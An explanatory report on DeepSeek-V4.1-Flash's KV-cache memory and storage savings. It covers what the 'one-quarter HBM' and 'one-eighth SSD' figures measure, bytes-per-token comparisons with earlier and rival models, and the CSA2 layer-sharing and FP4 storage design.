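# Memory and storage efficiency of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (September and October 2026)

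## What did DeepSeek release, and what do "one-quarter" and "one-eighth" measure?

DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash is a large language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released on 10 September 2026. It takes text and images as input and produces text. It is open-weight, so anyone may download it and run it on their own machines. In the release note, DeepSeek (2026) stated that the model's KV cache needs "1/4 the HBM" and "1/8 the SSD storage" that the previous generation's cache needed. The KV (key-value) cache is the record that a language model keeps of text it has already processed. HBM (high-bandwidth memory) is fast, expensive memory beside the processor. SSDs (solid-state drives) are slower and far cheaper.

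Both fractions describe only the cache. They exclude the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that make up the model and take up memory whether or not anyone is using it. DeepSeek-AI's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), compares the cache with that of V4-Flash, DeepSeek's previous small model, at the same text length or workload. The fractions don't show how V4.1-Flash compares with other companies' models, or with comparable systems in general.

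### From tokens to a cache

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. Software splits the text into tokens and replaces each one with a vector, which is a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers (40 in V4.1-Flash), and each layer revises each token's vector using the tokens before it. The model uses the last token's final vector to compute a probability for every possible next token. The serving software picks one, appends it to the text, and repeats the process.

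Attention is the step in which a layer brings in information from earlier tokens. From each token's vector the layer computes three more vectors: a query, a key and a value. The query works like a search term, the key like a label to match against search terms, and the value is the content that a match delivers. In the standard form of attention, the layer multiplies the query *q* of the token at position *i* with the key *k* of each position *j* up to and including *i*, and turns the resulting scores into weights that add up to 1:

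weight(*i*, *j*) = exp(*q*ᵢ · *k*ⱼ / √*d*) ÷ Σ exp(*q*ᵢ · *k*ₘ / √*d*), with the sum running over all positions *m* ≤ *i*

Here *d* is the length of a key. The layer multiplies each value by its weight, adds up the results, and uses the sum to update the token's vector. In the sentence "The test failed because it expected 12", the query for "it" may closely match the key for "test", which gives the value for "test" a large weight in the update to the vector for "it".

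A token's key and value stay useful as the text continues, because the layer compares every later token's query with that key. The layer uses each query only once. Later text does not change these keys and values, because attention at each position uses only that position and earlier ones. The vector at position 50, for example, depends only on positions 1 to 50. The serving software can therefore compute each key and value once and keep them in a store called the KV cache. Without it, the model would have to reprocess a 10,000-token text to write token 10,001.

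The saving in computation costs memory. In an ordinary design,

cache size in bytes = tokens × layers × numbers stored per token in each layer × bytes per number

so a text twice as long needs a cache twice as large. An engineer who wants a smaller cache for the same text has to bring down one of the other factors, or store fewer entries than there are tokens.

V4-Flash and V4.1-Flash each keep two kinds of entries in the cache. The global KV covers the whole context, which is all the text available to the model at a given moment and can reach one million tokens in both models. It consists of the main keys and values and a second set of keys for the indexer, a small scoring component that selects which entries a query reads. The sliding-window KV covers only the latest 128 tokens, and each layer keeps its own. Because the sliding-window KV stops growing at 128 tokens, the global KV makes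 up nearly all of the cache in a long session.

### One agent session

A model serves a request in two phases. In prefill, it processes the input. All the input tokens are available from the start, so the processor can handle many of them at once. In decode, the model writes its output one token at a time, because each token depends on the one before it.

The input is short for an ordinary question but grows long for an agent, which is a language model together with software that lets it act in steps, such as running commands and opening files. Suppose a programmer asks an agent to repair a failing test. The software sends the model a first request of 10,000 tokens, containing general instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the task. The model outputs a 200-token command to run the test. The software runs it, adds the 1,800 tokens of test output to the first request and the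 command, and sends the whole text back as a second request. The model then outputs a 200-token request for a source file, which the software supplies. Next, the model outputs 500 tokens to edit the file and run the test again. Once the software returns the result, the model writes a 300-token report to the programmer.

| Request | New material at the end of the input | Input tokens | Already processed | New |
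|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Instructions, tool descriptions, task | 10,000 | 0 | 10,000 |
| 2 | Output of the first test run | 12,000 | 10,200 | 1,800 |
| 3 | Source file | 16,000 | 12,200 | 3,800 |
| 4 | Output of the second test run | 18,000 | 16,500 | 1,500 |
| Total | | 56,000 | 38,900 | 17,100 |

The token counts in the example are invented, but the pattern is typical. OpenAI's *Better prompt caching for GPT-6* (2026) describes agents' requests as building on one another and often carrying forward the same instructions, tool definitions and earlier context. In the example, the model reads 56,000 tokens and writes 1,200, and it has already processed 69 percent of that input in an earlier request. The share would be much higher in a session of several hundred steps.

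If the server still has the keys and values from the earlier request, it can load them and run prefill on the new tokens only. This is called a cache hit. The match has to start at the first token, so a passage that recurs in the middle of an otherwise new text does not count. DeepSeek set out this rule in August 2024, when it began to keep caches on disk for users of its API, the interface through which other programs call its models. The rule is needed because of attention, through which changing one word of the instructions can change the vectors of all later tokens from the first layer's output onwards, so the old keys and values no longer fit.

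A cache hit saves time as well as computation. DeepSeek reported that the wait for the first token of the answer fell from 13 seconds to half a second for a 128,000-token prompt with much repeated text. Users also pay less for cache hits on V4.1-Flash, a fiftieth of the normal input price, going by the prices in TechNode's *DeepSeek formally launches V4.1 Flash, routes V4 Pro requests to Flash* (2026).

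### HBM, host memory and SSD

For every new token it writes, the model reads the cache in layer after layer, so the entries need to be in HBM, where the processor can reach them fastest. DeepSeek's researchers call this part of the cache the runtime KV. A processor has a fixed amount of HBM, so a smaller runtime cache lets the same machine serve more sessions at a time, or longer ones.

Between requests, the test in the example may run for ten minutes, or the programmer may go home and resume the session the next morning. Leaving the entries for 18,000 tokens in HBM all that time would waste scarce memory, and deleting them would force a full prefill later. Servers therefore keep a copy somewhere cheaper. This can be host memory, which is the server's ordinary DRAM, or SSD, which is slower still but holds much more per dollar. DeepSeek calls this copy persistent KV and keeps the global part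 of it for at least 72 hours.

"One-quarter" refers to the size of the runtime cache relative to V4-Flash's. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* reports a global KV of 890 bytes per token, roughly a quarter of V4-Flash's, so the global KV for the 18,000-token session takes up about 16 megabytes instead of about 64. The runtime cache also includes the sliding-window KV, which does not grow with the text, so one-quarter describes the whole cache well only when the text is long. The ratio could be rather different for a request of a few hundred tokens.

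DeepSeek's researchers say the persistent cache shrinks to one-eighth of its former size "under identical workloads". The condition matters because the amount stored on SSD depends not only on the model but also on how many sessions the servers handle, how many turns each session has, and how long the servers keep the entries. The one-eighth combines two reductions. DeepSeek no longer stores sliding-window KV in the persistent cache, where it took up nearly half the space in the V4 service, and the remaining global KV is a quarter of its former size, which gives roughly ½ × ¼ = ⅛. The servers still hold sliding-window entries for some minutes in a pool of host memory, which the one-eighth does not include.

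Both numbers come from DeepSeek, but outsiders can check the one-quarter figure more easily because it follows from the designs of the two models, which DeepSeek has published. The one-eighth figure depends partly on the mix of requests that DeepSeek's servers receive. A service whose users send a few very long documents would have stored less sliding-window KV on its drives, so it would save less by dropping it.

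### Parameters and number formats

Training sets a model's parameters, also called weights, which then stay the same from one request to the next. V4.1-Flash has many more parameters than V4-Flash. DeepSeek (2026) announced in April that V4-Flash has 284 billion. V4.1-Flash has 552 billion in its backbone, the main stack of layers, and another 196 billion in Engram, a set of large lookup tables indexed by short sequences of tokens. A server can keep these tables outside HBM.

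V4-Flash and V4.1-Flash are both mixture-of-experts models. Each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. V4.1-Flash has 384 of these experts per layer and uses six per token, plus one shared expert that processes every token. The parameters used to process a token are called active parameters. V4-Flash has 13 billion active parameters. V4.1-Flash has 8 billion during prefill and 16 billion during decode, because most input tokens pass through only the lower half of the layers.

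The number of active parameters is a good guide to how much computation a token takes, but not to how much memory the model needs. The next token may use six different experts, so the server has to keep every expert readily available.

The number format determines how much memory a given set of parameters or cache entries takes. BF16, a common format for training, uses 16 bits, or two bytes, per number. FP8 uses about eight bits and FP4 about four. Four bits allow only 16 different patterns, too few on their own to represent the model's full range of numbers accurately. FP4 formats therefore give each small group of numbers a shared scale factor, so the same patterns can represent large numbers in one group and tiny ones in another. The scale factors add a fraction of a bit per number.

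V4.1-Flash uses FP4 in both its cache and some of its weights. It stores its main keys and values in FP4, where V4-Flash used FP8, which accounts for part of the saving in the cache. The routed experts' weights are also in a four-bit format, and nearly all the other weights are in an eight-bit format, according to *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash*, a guide to running the model with the open-source serving program vLLM.

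If the 552 billion backbone parameters took exactly four bits each, they would fill 276 gigabytes, about 17,000 times as much as the global KV of the example session. Shrinking the cache to a quarter of its size therefore makes almost no difference to the total memory used by a machine with a single user and a context of this length. The saving matters to a company like DeepSeek, whose servers hold one set of weights for many sessions, each with its own cache.

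### From the April preview to the October headline

The name V4-Flash covers more than one set of weights. DeepSeek first released the model on 24 April 2026 as part of "DeepSeek-V4 Preview", alongside the much larger V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters. On 31 July it put an official version of V4-Flash on its API. According to DeepSeek's *Change Log* (2026), this version kept the preview's architecture and size, and the company redid only the post-training, the later stage that shapes how a model behaves. The number of bytes a cache needs per token depends on the architecture and the number format, so the baseline for the one-quarter is the same for both versions.

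V4.1-Flash followed on 10 September. DeepSeek retired V4-Flash from its API the same day and redirected requests for it to the new model. It also told API users that requests for V4-Pro would go to V4.1-Flash from 14 September, as TechNode reported.

On 17 October DeepSeek replaced the September weights in its own services with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash-1017, the 1017 update. DeepSeek (2026) listed stronger benchmark results, faster completion of tasks and shorter outputs in its note on the update. It added that reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, had made the model better at building whole software projects from scratch. The note contains no figures for HBM, SSD or the cache. Deccan Chronicle's *DeepSeek Pushes Out Updated AI Model It Says is Faster, Leaner* (2026), a Bloomberg story, quotes only the same gains in benchmark results, speed and output length from DeepSeek's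 posts, although "leaner" in the title could suggest that the model also uses less memory.

vLLM contributors class the October version as a minor "weight update". DeepSeek published it on the model-sharing site Hugging Face under the architecture label "deepseek_v41", with a licence that permits almost any use. Changing only the weights, and not the architecture, leaves the number of bytes per token the same, so the September figure of one-quarter also applies to the October model. The one-eighth figure applies too, as long as DeepSeek manages its storage in the same way.

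DeepSeek did not call the October update a preview. In its list of releases up to 13 November, only the V4 release of 24 April has "preview" in its name. On 20 October, three days after the update, DeepSeek announced that it was open-sourcing DeepInfer, the software it uses to serve V4.1-Flash. Global Times' *DeepSeek announces open-sourcing inference framework DeepInfer to reduce compute costs, energy consumption* (2026) gives the company's figure of 155 trillion tokens a day for a single cluster of machines.

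The two fractions reached a wider English-speaking readership on 23 October, when the computer hardware news site Tom's Hardware published Ferreira's *Deepseek's latest AI model is smarter than ever* (2026). According to the full headline, the model uses "one-quarter of the HBM and one-eighth of SSD storage" but has trouble with hallucinations, the false statements that language models present as fact. The numbers match those in DeepSeek's September note, but the headline omits the word "cache" and the baseline model.

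The same shortened version had appeared in Chinese on the day of the release. *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash模型正式发布*, a bulletin from the financial news site Wallstreetcn (华尔街见闻), states in its headline that demand for HBM falls to a quarter and demand for SSD to an eighth. Only the text below the headline explains that the reduction applies to the KV cache. Without that qualification, the fractions seem to describe all the hardware the model needs. A buyer who took the headline literally would equip a server with a quarter of the HBM that V4-Flash required, which would very probably be too little to hold the weights of V4.1-Flash.

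## How large was the cache before, and how does it compare with other models' caches?

V4-Flash, the baseline for the one-quarter, already had a small cache. Its global KV takes up about 3,500 bytes per token, where DeepSeek's first model needed roughly 389,000. In *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, DeepSeek's researchers name three ways to bring this number down. A designer can make each entry smaller, store one entry for several tokens, or let fewer layers keep a cache of their own. For a model with several kinds of layer,

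bytes per token = sum, over all layers that keep their own cache, of (bytes per entry ÷ tokens per entry)

The three savings multiply, so halving along each of them makes the cache eight times smaller.

### Smaller entries: a shared latent vector

The attention step described earlier used one query, one key and one value per token. Each layer actually runs many of these computations, called heads, in parallel. In the original design every head has its own keys and values, which takes a lot of memory. The developers of the serving program SGLang calculated how much for a layer shaped like those of Kimi K3, a 2026 model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. With 96 heads and 128 numbers in each key and value, one token takes 96 × 128 × 2 × 2 = 49,152 bytes per layer in BF16.

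Many developers let a group of heads share one key and one value, which is called grouped-query attention. Meta's Llama-3-70B does this with groups of eight, and its cache takes 0.33 megabytes per token across all layers, according to *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (2026).

DeepSeek went further in 2024 with V2, which introduced multi-head latent attention (MLA). An MLA layer multiplies each token's vector by a matrix to get a much shorter vector *c*, the latent, and the server stores only that. The keys and values of all heads follow from *c* by multiplication with further matrices. If *U* is the matrix that turns the latent into one head's key, then

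*q* · (*Uc*) = (*U*ᵀ*q*) · *c*

so the server can transform the query once and compare it directly with every stored latent. It never has to write out the full keys.

Most models mark a token's position by rotating parts of its query and key through an angle that depends on the position, a method called rotary position embedding (RoPE). This rotation would come between *q* and *U* and differ for every stored token, so the shortcut would no longer work. MLA therefore keeps position out of the latent and stores it in a separate short key that all heads share. *NVFP4-MLA* (Ni, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual sizes as 512 numbers for the latent and 64 for the positional key. Together they take 1,152 bytes in BF16, less than a fortieth of the 49,152 bytes above.

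V2 needed 69,120 bytes per token in this format, about a fifth of Llama-3-70B's figure. DeepSeek kept the design for V3 and R1, which have one more layer and need 70,272.

### V3.2 read less of the cache but stored more

In 2025, DeepSeek added the indexer with V3.2. Each query now reads only the 2,048 entries that the indexer scores highest, which saves a great deal of computation in a long text but saves no storage. *XM-Sparse* (Sun, Liao and colleagues, 2026) points out that the server has to keep the full history, because a later query may need an entry that the current one skips.

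The indexer also stores its own keys, which add 128 numbers per token in each layer. Sebastian Raschka's *kv cache calculations*, a set of worked examples for many open models, puts V3.2's cache at 85,888 bytes per token in BF16, which is 22 percent more than V3's.

Servers normally store these entries in fewer bits. Sun and colleagues use main entries of 656 bytes, a size consistent with 512 one-byte numbers, 64 two-byte numbers for position and 16 bytes of scale factors. An indexer key in FP8 takes 132 bytes, including its scale. V3.2 has 61 layers, so its cache takes 61 × (656 + 132) = 48,068 bytes per token.

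### V4 stores one entry for several tokens

Up to V3.2, every token had its own cache entry in every layer. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on V4-Flash and V4-Pro, describes two kinds of attention that change this.

Compressed Sparse Attention (CSA) stores one entry for every four tokens. The layer first computes two candidate vectors for each token, *a* and *b*, each with 512 numbers. An entry then combines the *a* vectors of its own four tokens with the *b* vectors of the four tokens before them:

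entry = Σ *s*ⱼ ⊙ *a*ⱼ (own four tokens) + Σ *s*ⱼ ⊙ *b*ⱼ (previous four tokens)

The sign ⊙ means that the vectors are multiplied number by number. The layer learns in training how to compute the weights *s* from the tokens. For each of the 512 numbers, the weights add up to 1 over the eight tokens. In a line of test output, for instance, they could favour a file name over the punctuation around it. Each token contributes to two neighbouring entries, which softens the boundaries between groups, but there is still only one entry for every four tokens.

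A million tokens leave 250,000 entries per CSA layer, too many to read for every new token, so CSA keeps the indexer from V3.2. The layer compresses the indexer's keys four to one in the same way. The score of entry *s* for the token at position *t* is

score(*t*, *s*) = Σ *w*ₕ × max(0, *q*ₕ · *k*ₛ)

where the sum runs over 64 small indexer heads, *q*ₕ is a head's query, *w*ₕ is its weight for this token and *k*ₛ is the entry's indexer key. In V4-Flash, the query then reads the 512 entries with the highest scores.

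Heavily Compressed Attention (HCA) combines each group of 128 tokens into one entry, with no overlap between groups. At one million tokens, that leaves about 8,000 entries, few enough for every query to attend to all of them, so HCA layers have no indexer. The V4 models alternate these layers, which cover the whole text in less detail, with CSA layers, which can select details from anywhere in it.

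Neither type can supply the most recent text, because a query may only read entries for complete groups. An entry that included later tokens would reveal what the model is supposed to predict. The vLLM team notes that near the start of a text, before the first 128 tokens are complete, an HCA layer has no compressed entry. Every layer therefore also reads uncompressed entries for the latest 128 tokens, called the sliding-window KV.

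V4 also made the entries slightly smaller. One vector of 512 numbers serves as both key and value for all heads. Its last 64 numbers encode position, so V4 no longer stores a separate positional key. Because the value now also contains position information, the layer applies a reverse rotation to its output.

### The V4-Flash baseline, byte by byte

V4-Flash has 43 layers. The first two use only the sliding window, and the other 41 alternate between CSA and HCA. *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026), a study that ran experiments on the published model, reports that 21 of those 41 layers have an indexer and 20 use 128-to-1 compression.

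DeepSeek stores the 64 positional numbers of each main entry in BF16 and the other 448 in FP8, so an entry takes 128 + 448 = 576 bytes. It stores the 128 numbers of each indexer key in MXFP4, an FP4 format with a one-byte scale for every 32 numbers, so a key takes 64 + 4 = 68 bytes.

| Part of the global KV | Bytes per entry | Tokens per entry | Layers | Bytes per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSA, main KV | 576 | 4 | 21 | 3,024 |
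| CSA, indexer keys | 68 | 4 | 21 | 357 |
| HCA, main KV | 576 | 128 | 20 | 90 |
| Total | | | | 3,471 |

The baseline of 3,471 bytes per token is 3.9 times V4.1-Flash's 890 bytes, so DeepSeek's "roughly 1/4" holds. The baseline leaves out the scale factors for the FP8 numbers, whose size the V4 report does not give. One byte for every 64 numbers would add 38 bytes per token, and the ratio would still round to 3.9. The format of the indexer keys matters a little more. vLLM stores them in FP4 only if the operator turns that option on. With FP8 keys of 132 bytes, the baseline would be 3,807 bytes and the ratio 4.3.

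The CSA layers hold nearly all of the baseline. The 20 HCA layers are almost half of the layers with global KV but account for less than 3 percent of the bytes. If its entries use the same format, the sliding-window KV adds a fixed 3.2 megabytes (43 × 128 × 576 bytes), as much as the global KV of about 900 tokens.

The same arithmetic reproduces other ratios that DeepSeek has published. The V4 report puts V4-Flash's cache at 7 percent of V3.2's for a text of one million tokens, and 3,471 ÷ 48,068 is 7.2 percent. For V4-Pro, which has 30 CSA and 31 HCA layers, the calculation gives 10.3 percent and the report gives 10. The report also compares the V4 models with a common form of grouped-query attention, which has eight sets of keys and values of 128 numbers each in BF16. A 43-layer model of that kind would need 176,128 bytes per token, and V4-Flash needs 2 percent of that, as reported. Given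 these matches, the assumptions about formats are very probably right.

DeepSeek says global KV per token fell 437-fold from its first model, V1, to V4.1-Flash. The figure of 389,000 bytes per token for V1 comes from that ratio. At that size, the cache for the 18,000-token example session would take up 7 gigabytes, compared with 16 megabytes for V4.1-Flash.

Most of the reduction in cache size happened before V4.1-Flash. From V1 to V3.2, the cache shrank to about an eighth of its size, mainly through MLA and FP8. V4-Flash then cut it to a fourteenth of V3.2's, the largest single step, and V4.1-Flash cut it to a quarter of V4-Flash's. Part of the 437-fold reduction comes from number formats rather than model design. Sebastian Raschka calculates that V4.1-Flash's cache would take 3,200 bytes per token in BF16. If the V1 figure is also for BF16, the reduction at equal precision is about 120-fold.

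### Other open models of 2026

The configuration files and technical reports of other open models give enough information to calculate the bytes per token. A fair comparison requires the same number format, so the table gives each cache in BF16, and also in a more compact format where a source supplies one.

| Model | BF16, bytes per token | More compact format, bytes per token |
|---|---|---|
| V4.1-Flash | 3,200 | 890 (FP4) |
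| V4-Flash | 6,880 | 3,471 (main KV in FP8 and BF16, indexer keys in FP4) |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 11,968 | – |
| Kimi K3 | 27,648 | 13,824 (FP8); 9,072 (mostly FP4) |
| Mistral Large 4 | 82,688 | – |
| GLM-5.3 | 95,232 | 53,940 (main KV in FP8 and BF16, indexer keys in FP8) |

V4.1-Flash has the smallest cache per token in both columns, and V4-Flash has the second smallest. In the BF16 column, which compares the models at equal precision, V4.1-Flash's cache is a little under half the size of V4-Flash's. V4.1-Flash also stores the numbers in fewer bits, which reduces its cache to one-quarter the size of V4-Flash's.

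GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, is the closest model in size, with 744 billion parameters compared with V4.1-Flash's 748 billion (including Engram). Like V3.2, it uses MLA with an indexer and stores one entry per token in each of its 78 layers. Its developers reduced the memory used by the indexer. Sun and colleagues measured 363 megabytes of indexer keys for a text of 128K (131,072) tokens, which corresponds to 21 layers storing a 132-byte key per token. *LongStraw* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the same arrangement in the preceding GLM-5.2, where 21 layers have their own indexer and the other 57 reuse the selections from those indexers. However, the indexer keys were the smaller part of the cache. The main KV alone takes 78 × 656 = 51,168 bytes per token, and the whole cache is about 60 times as large as V4.1-Flash's in the formats that servers use, or 30 times in BF16.

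Mistral Large 4 also shares some of its main KV. Nine of its 72 layers reuse an earlier layer's cache, and the other 63 keep their own. V4.1-Flash uses a design called CSA2 to keep four main KV caches in total.

Moonshot AI took a different approach with Kimi K3. Its predecessor, K2.5, used MLA in all 61 layers, while K3 uses it in only 24 of its 93 (LMSYS, 2026). The other 69 use Kimi Delta Attention, a form of linear attention in which each layer keeps a running summary of the text. The layer updates this summary with each token, but the summary stays the same size however long the text gets. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, nearly four times as many as GLM-5.3, but its cache grows by less than a third as many bytes per token in BF16.

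The figures for K3 in the table leave out these summaries, which SGLang's developers say take up about 54 megabytes per request on each processor. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) estimates, from assumed layer dimensions, that the summaries take up more memory than the growing part of the cache for texts of up to about 8,000 tokens. The bytes per token therefore understate K3's memory use for short requests.

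The size of K3's cache also depends on the storage format. Ni and colleagues at NVIDIA stored K3's entries in FP4 in 22 of the 24 MLA layers and in FP8 in the other two, and added a correction for the 64 numbers most sensitive to rounding. The cache fell to 9,072 bytes per token, while the average score on nine benchmarks stayed at 80.3 percent. Plain FP4 without the correction lowered the score to 63.8 percent. Even with the smaller cache, K3 needs ten times as many bytes per token as V4.1-Flash.

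GLM-5.3-Flash comes closest to DeepSeek's models in cache size. By Sebastian Raschka's count, only 11 of its layers have a cache that grows with the text, and each indexer key covers four tokens, though its main entries cover one token each. In BF16, its cache takes 3.7 times as much memory as V4.1-Flash's, but only 1.7 times as much as V4-Flash's.

A smaller cache does not reduce the need for HBM by the same factor, because the serving software determines how much of the cache stays there. For a 128K-token text, GLM-5.3's cache takes 7.1 gigabytes and V4.1-Flash's global KV takes 117 megabytes. Some serving systems for models with an indexer move the main KV to host memory and keep only the indexer keys and a buffer of recently used entries in HBM. With the buffer size that Sun and colleagues use by default, 4,096 entries per layer, GLM-5.3 would need about 570 megabytes of HBM for this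 text, which is five times V4.1-Flash's figure instead of 60 times. However, at a typical rate of misses, the processor has to fetch about 16 megabytes from host memory for every token the model writes, and host memory still has to hold the other gigabytes.

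## How does the model keep its runtime cache to 890 bytes per token?

Only four of V4.1-Flash's 40 layers write global KV, and they store it at about four bits per number. Another 34 layers read the entries from one of these four, and the remaining two attend only to the 128-token window. DeepSeek calls this design Compressed Sparse Attention 2 (CSA2). It developed from the CSA layers in V4-Flash, each of which kept its own global KV.

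### Earlier designs that share between layers

In an ordinary model every layer computes its own keys and values, so the cache grows with the number of layers. In *Reducing Transformer Key-Value Cache Size with Cross-Layer Attention*, Brandon, Mishra and colleagues (2024) had one layer compute keys and values and the adjacent layer reuse them. This halved the cache of models whose heads already shared a single key and value, with nearly the same accuracy.

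According to the survey *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (2026), a layer that reads another layer's cache still keeps its own queries, attention weights, output matrix and feed-forward network. Two layers can therefore attend to different tokens even though they read the same entries. If one source layer serves *c* layers, the cache shrinks by a factor of about *c*.

In models with an indexer, layers can also share the list of entries that the indexer has selected. DeepSeek's researchers cite two designs from 2026 that do this. IndexCache reuses a selection in several layers, which reduces indexer computation. YOIO ("You Only Index Once") selects entries once and uses that selection in all layers. HySparse, also from 2026, shares the cache itself. Its sparse layers read only selected entries, which they take from the cache of layers that attend to the whole text.

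*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* identifies a weakness in each approach. Reusing a selection does not shrink the main KV, because each layer still stores its own entries. In GLM-5.3, for example, most of the 78 layers have no indexer of their own, but all 78 store main KV. The researchers think a single selection for the whole network limits performance. HySparse still contains layers with full attention, which use a lot of resources on long texts.

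CSA2 combines sharing between layers with the other two ways of shrinking a cache, smaller entries and fewer entries per token. A layer can use another layer's cache and still select its own entries to read, whereas earlier designs tended to tie these two decisions together. DeepSeek also shares more widely than Brandon and colleagues, who halved the cache. In V4.1-Flash, one source layer serves six layers in the lower half of the model and 20 in the upper half.

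### What a source layer writes into the cache

A CSA2 layer that produces global KV multiplies each token's vector by two learned matrices. The first product, *c*, contains 512 numbers and carries the content for the cache. The second, *z*, also contains 512 numbers and determines how much of that content goes into the entry. In the lower half of the model each entry covers two tokens:

entry = *s*₁ ⊙ *c*₁ + *s*₂ ⊙ *c*₂, with *s*₁ = exp(*z*₁) ÷ (exp(*z*₁) + exp(*z*₂)) and *s*₂ = 1 − *s*₁

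The layer does this separately for each of the 512 numbers, so the first token may supply most of one number and the second token most of the next. In the upper half, each entry covers only one token, so the entry is simply *c*.

This is simpler than the compression in V4-Flash, where each CSA entry drew on eight tokens and overlapped with its neighbours. CSA2 has no overlap and omits the positional terms that V4-Flash added when computing the weights.

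When a text has an odd number of tokens, the last one is unpaired. LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day‑0 Support for DeepSeek‑V4.1*, written by developers of the serving program SGLang, explains that the source layers must hold the incomplete pair until decode supplies the missing token. Meanwhile, attention can reach the single token because it is in the sliding window.

The layer then normalises the entry, rotates its last 64 numbers to mark the position, as V4-Flash does, and rounds the result to FP4.

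The indexer also needs a key for each entry. A CSA layer in V4-Flash computed these keys from the tokens' vectors in a separate compression. A CSA2 layer instead multiplies the finished main entry by one more matrix to get a key of 128 numbers. DeepSeek's researchers say these changes simplify the implementation and make training more efficient.

### Full, Reindex and Reuse

DeepSeek gave each CSA2 layer one of three modes, and a layer's mode is the same for all texts. In every mode, the layer computes its own query and sliding-window KV. The modes differ in where the layer gets its other components.

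| Component | Full | Reindex | Reuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query | Own | Own | Own |
| Sliding-window KV | Own | Own | Own |
| Main KV | Own | From the latest Full layer | From the latest Full layer |
| Indexer keys | Own | From the latest Full layer | Not needed |
| Indexer query and scores | Own | Own | Not needed |
| Selected entries | Own | Own | From the latest Full or Reindex layer |

A Full layer writes main KV and indexer keys, compares its indexer query with all the indexer keys up to the current position, and selects the 512 highest-scoring entries. The scoring works as in V4-Flash, but with 32 indexer heads instead of 64.

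A Reindex layer writes no global KV. It computes a new indexer query, scores the keys the Full layer stored, and selects its own 512 entries. This takes some computation but no extra memory, and it lets the upper layers read different parts of the text.

A Reuse layer also skips the scoring and applies attention directly to the last selection, so it needs the least computation of the three. The drawback is that if a Full layer's indexer misses an important entry, the Reuse layers after it cannot read that entry either.

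None of the modes shares sliding-window KV. SGLang's *DeepSeek V4 1*, a guide to running the model, explains that each layer computes this KV from its own activations, which are its own vectors for the tokens. The KV therefore differs between layers, but the window is so small that sharing it would save little in a long session. DeepSeek's researchers describe the V4 design as a stack of layers that process local text, with compressed global context added. They simplified the global part and changed little in the local part.

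### The layout of the 40 layers

The published configuration divides the model's 40 layers into an encoder (the lower 20) and a decoder (the upper 20). Layers are numbered from 0.

| Layers | Mode | Tokens per entry | Source of main KV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | Sliding window only | – | – |
| 2–7 | Layer 2 Full, the rest Reuse | 2 | Layer 2 |
| 8–13 | Layer 8 Full, the rest Reuse | 2 | Layer 8 |
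| 14–19 | Layer 14 Full, the rest Reuse | 2 | Layer 14 |
| 20–23 | Layer 20 Full, the rest Reuse | 1 | Layer 20 |
| 24–27 | Layer 24 Reindex, the rest Reuse | 1 | Layer 20 |
| 28–31 | Layer 28 Reindex, the rest Reuse | 1 | Layer 20 |
| 32–35 | Layer 32 Reindex, the rest Reuse | 1 | Layer 20 |
| 36–39 | Layer 36 Reindex, the rest Reuse | 1 | Layer 20 |

That makes four Full layers, four Reindex layers and 30 Reuse layers. Eight layers select entries and only four store them.

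Developers outside DeepSeek describe the same layout. vLLM's *deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, a collection of settings for running the model, lists layers 2, 8, 14 and 20 as the only ones that compress their own KV. LMSYS also counts four layers that produce global KV, and eight that select entries. Both groups' programs run the published weights and would very probably produce nonsense if they read the wrong layer's cache, so their agreement is good evidence for the layout.

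Suppose the agent from the earlier example has 18,000 tokens in its context and is writing the next one. The latest token's vector first passes through layers 0 and 1, which attend only to the window. Layer 2 scores its 9,000 entries, selects 512 of them, and attends to those and the 128 entries in its window. Layers 3 to 7 each compute a new query and attend to the same 512 entries, plus their own windows. One layer might give most weight to the name of the failing test and another to the test's expected value.

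Layers 8 and 14 repeat the procedure with 9,000 entries each. Layer 20 has 18,000 entries, one per token. It selects 512, and layers 21 to 23 use that selection. At layer 24, the model selects again from layer 20's entries, but only from a smaller pool of candidates that layer 20 has picked out. The new selection may include lines of the source file that the previous one left out. The model selects again in the same way at layers 28, 32 and 36.

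After all 40 layers, the server holds 3 × 9,000 + 18,000 = 45,000 entries of global KV for this session. If every CSA2 layer kept its own entries, the server would hold 18 × 9,000 + 20 × 18,000 = 522,000.

The sharing complicates training. DeepSeek splits the model's layers across groups of processors, so a Reuse layer may be in a different group from its source. DeepSeek therefore sends the shared entries and selections along with the data that normally passes from one group to the next. It also places a copy of the indexer wherever a layer needs one and keeps the copies identical to a single original. The processors release the shared data once the last layer that uses it has finished.

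### Storing the main KV in FP4

The second part of the saving comes from storing each number of the main KV in a four-bit format called E2M1, which has one bit for the sign, two for the exponent and one for the fraction. It can represent 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6 and their negatives, 15 values in all. Each group of 16 numbers shares an eight-bit scale, and the server multiplies the stored values by this scale when it reads the entry.

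NVIDIA's *Pushing Intelligence to 4-bit* compares two ways of choosing the scale. In the MXFP4 format, 32 numbers share a scale that must be a power of two. In NVFP4, 16 numbers share a scale in the E4M3 format, which includes values between the powers of two. MXFP4 takes about 4.25 bits per number and NVFP4 about 4.5.

For example, suppose a group contains 2.4 and its largest number is 9. An E4M3 scale can be 1.5, which represents 9 exactly as 6 × 1.5 and rounds 2.4 to 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25. A power-of-two scale of 2 rounds 9 to 4 × 2 = 8 and 2.4 to 1 × 2 = 2. The smaller groups also help because one large number reduces the precision of at most 15 others.

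DeepSeek uses the finer scales for the main KV and MXFP4 for the indexer keys. The formats differ because the processor multiplies indexer queries and keys directly in FP4. This is fast, which matters because the indexer in a Full layer scores every entry in the text, but it requires hardware support. DeepSeek chose MXFP4 to cover as many kinds of processor as possible, although other formats were more accurate in its experiments.

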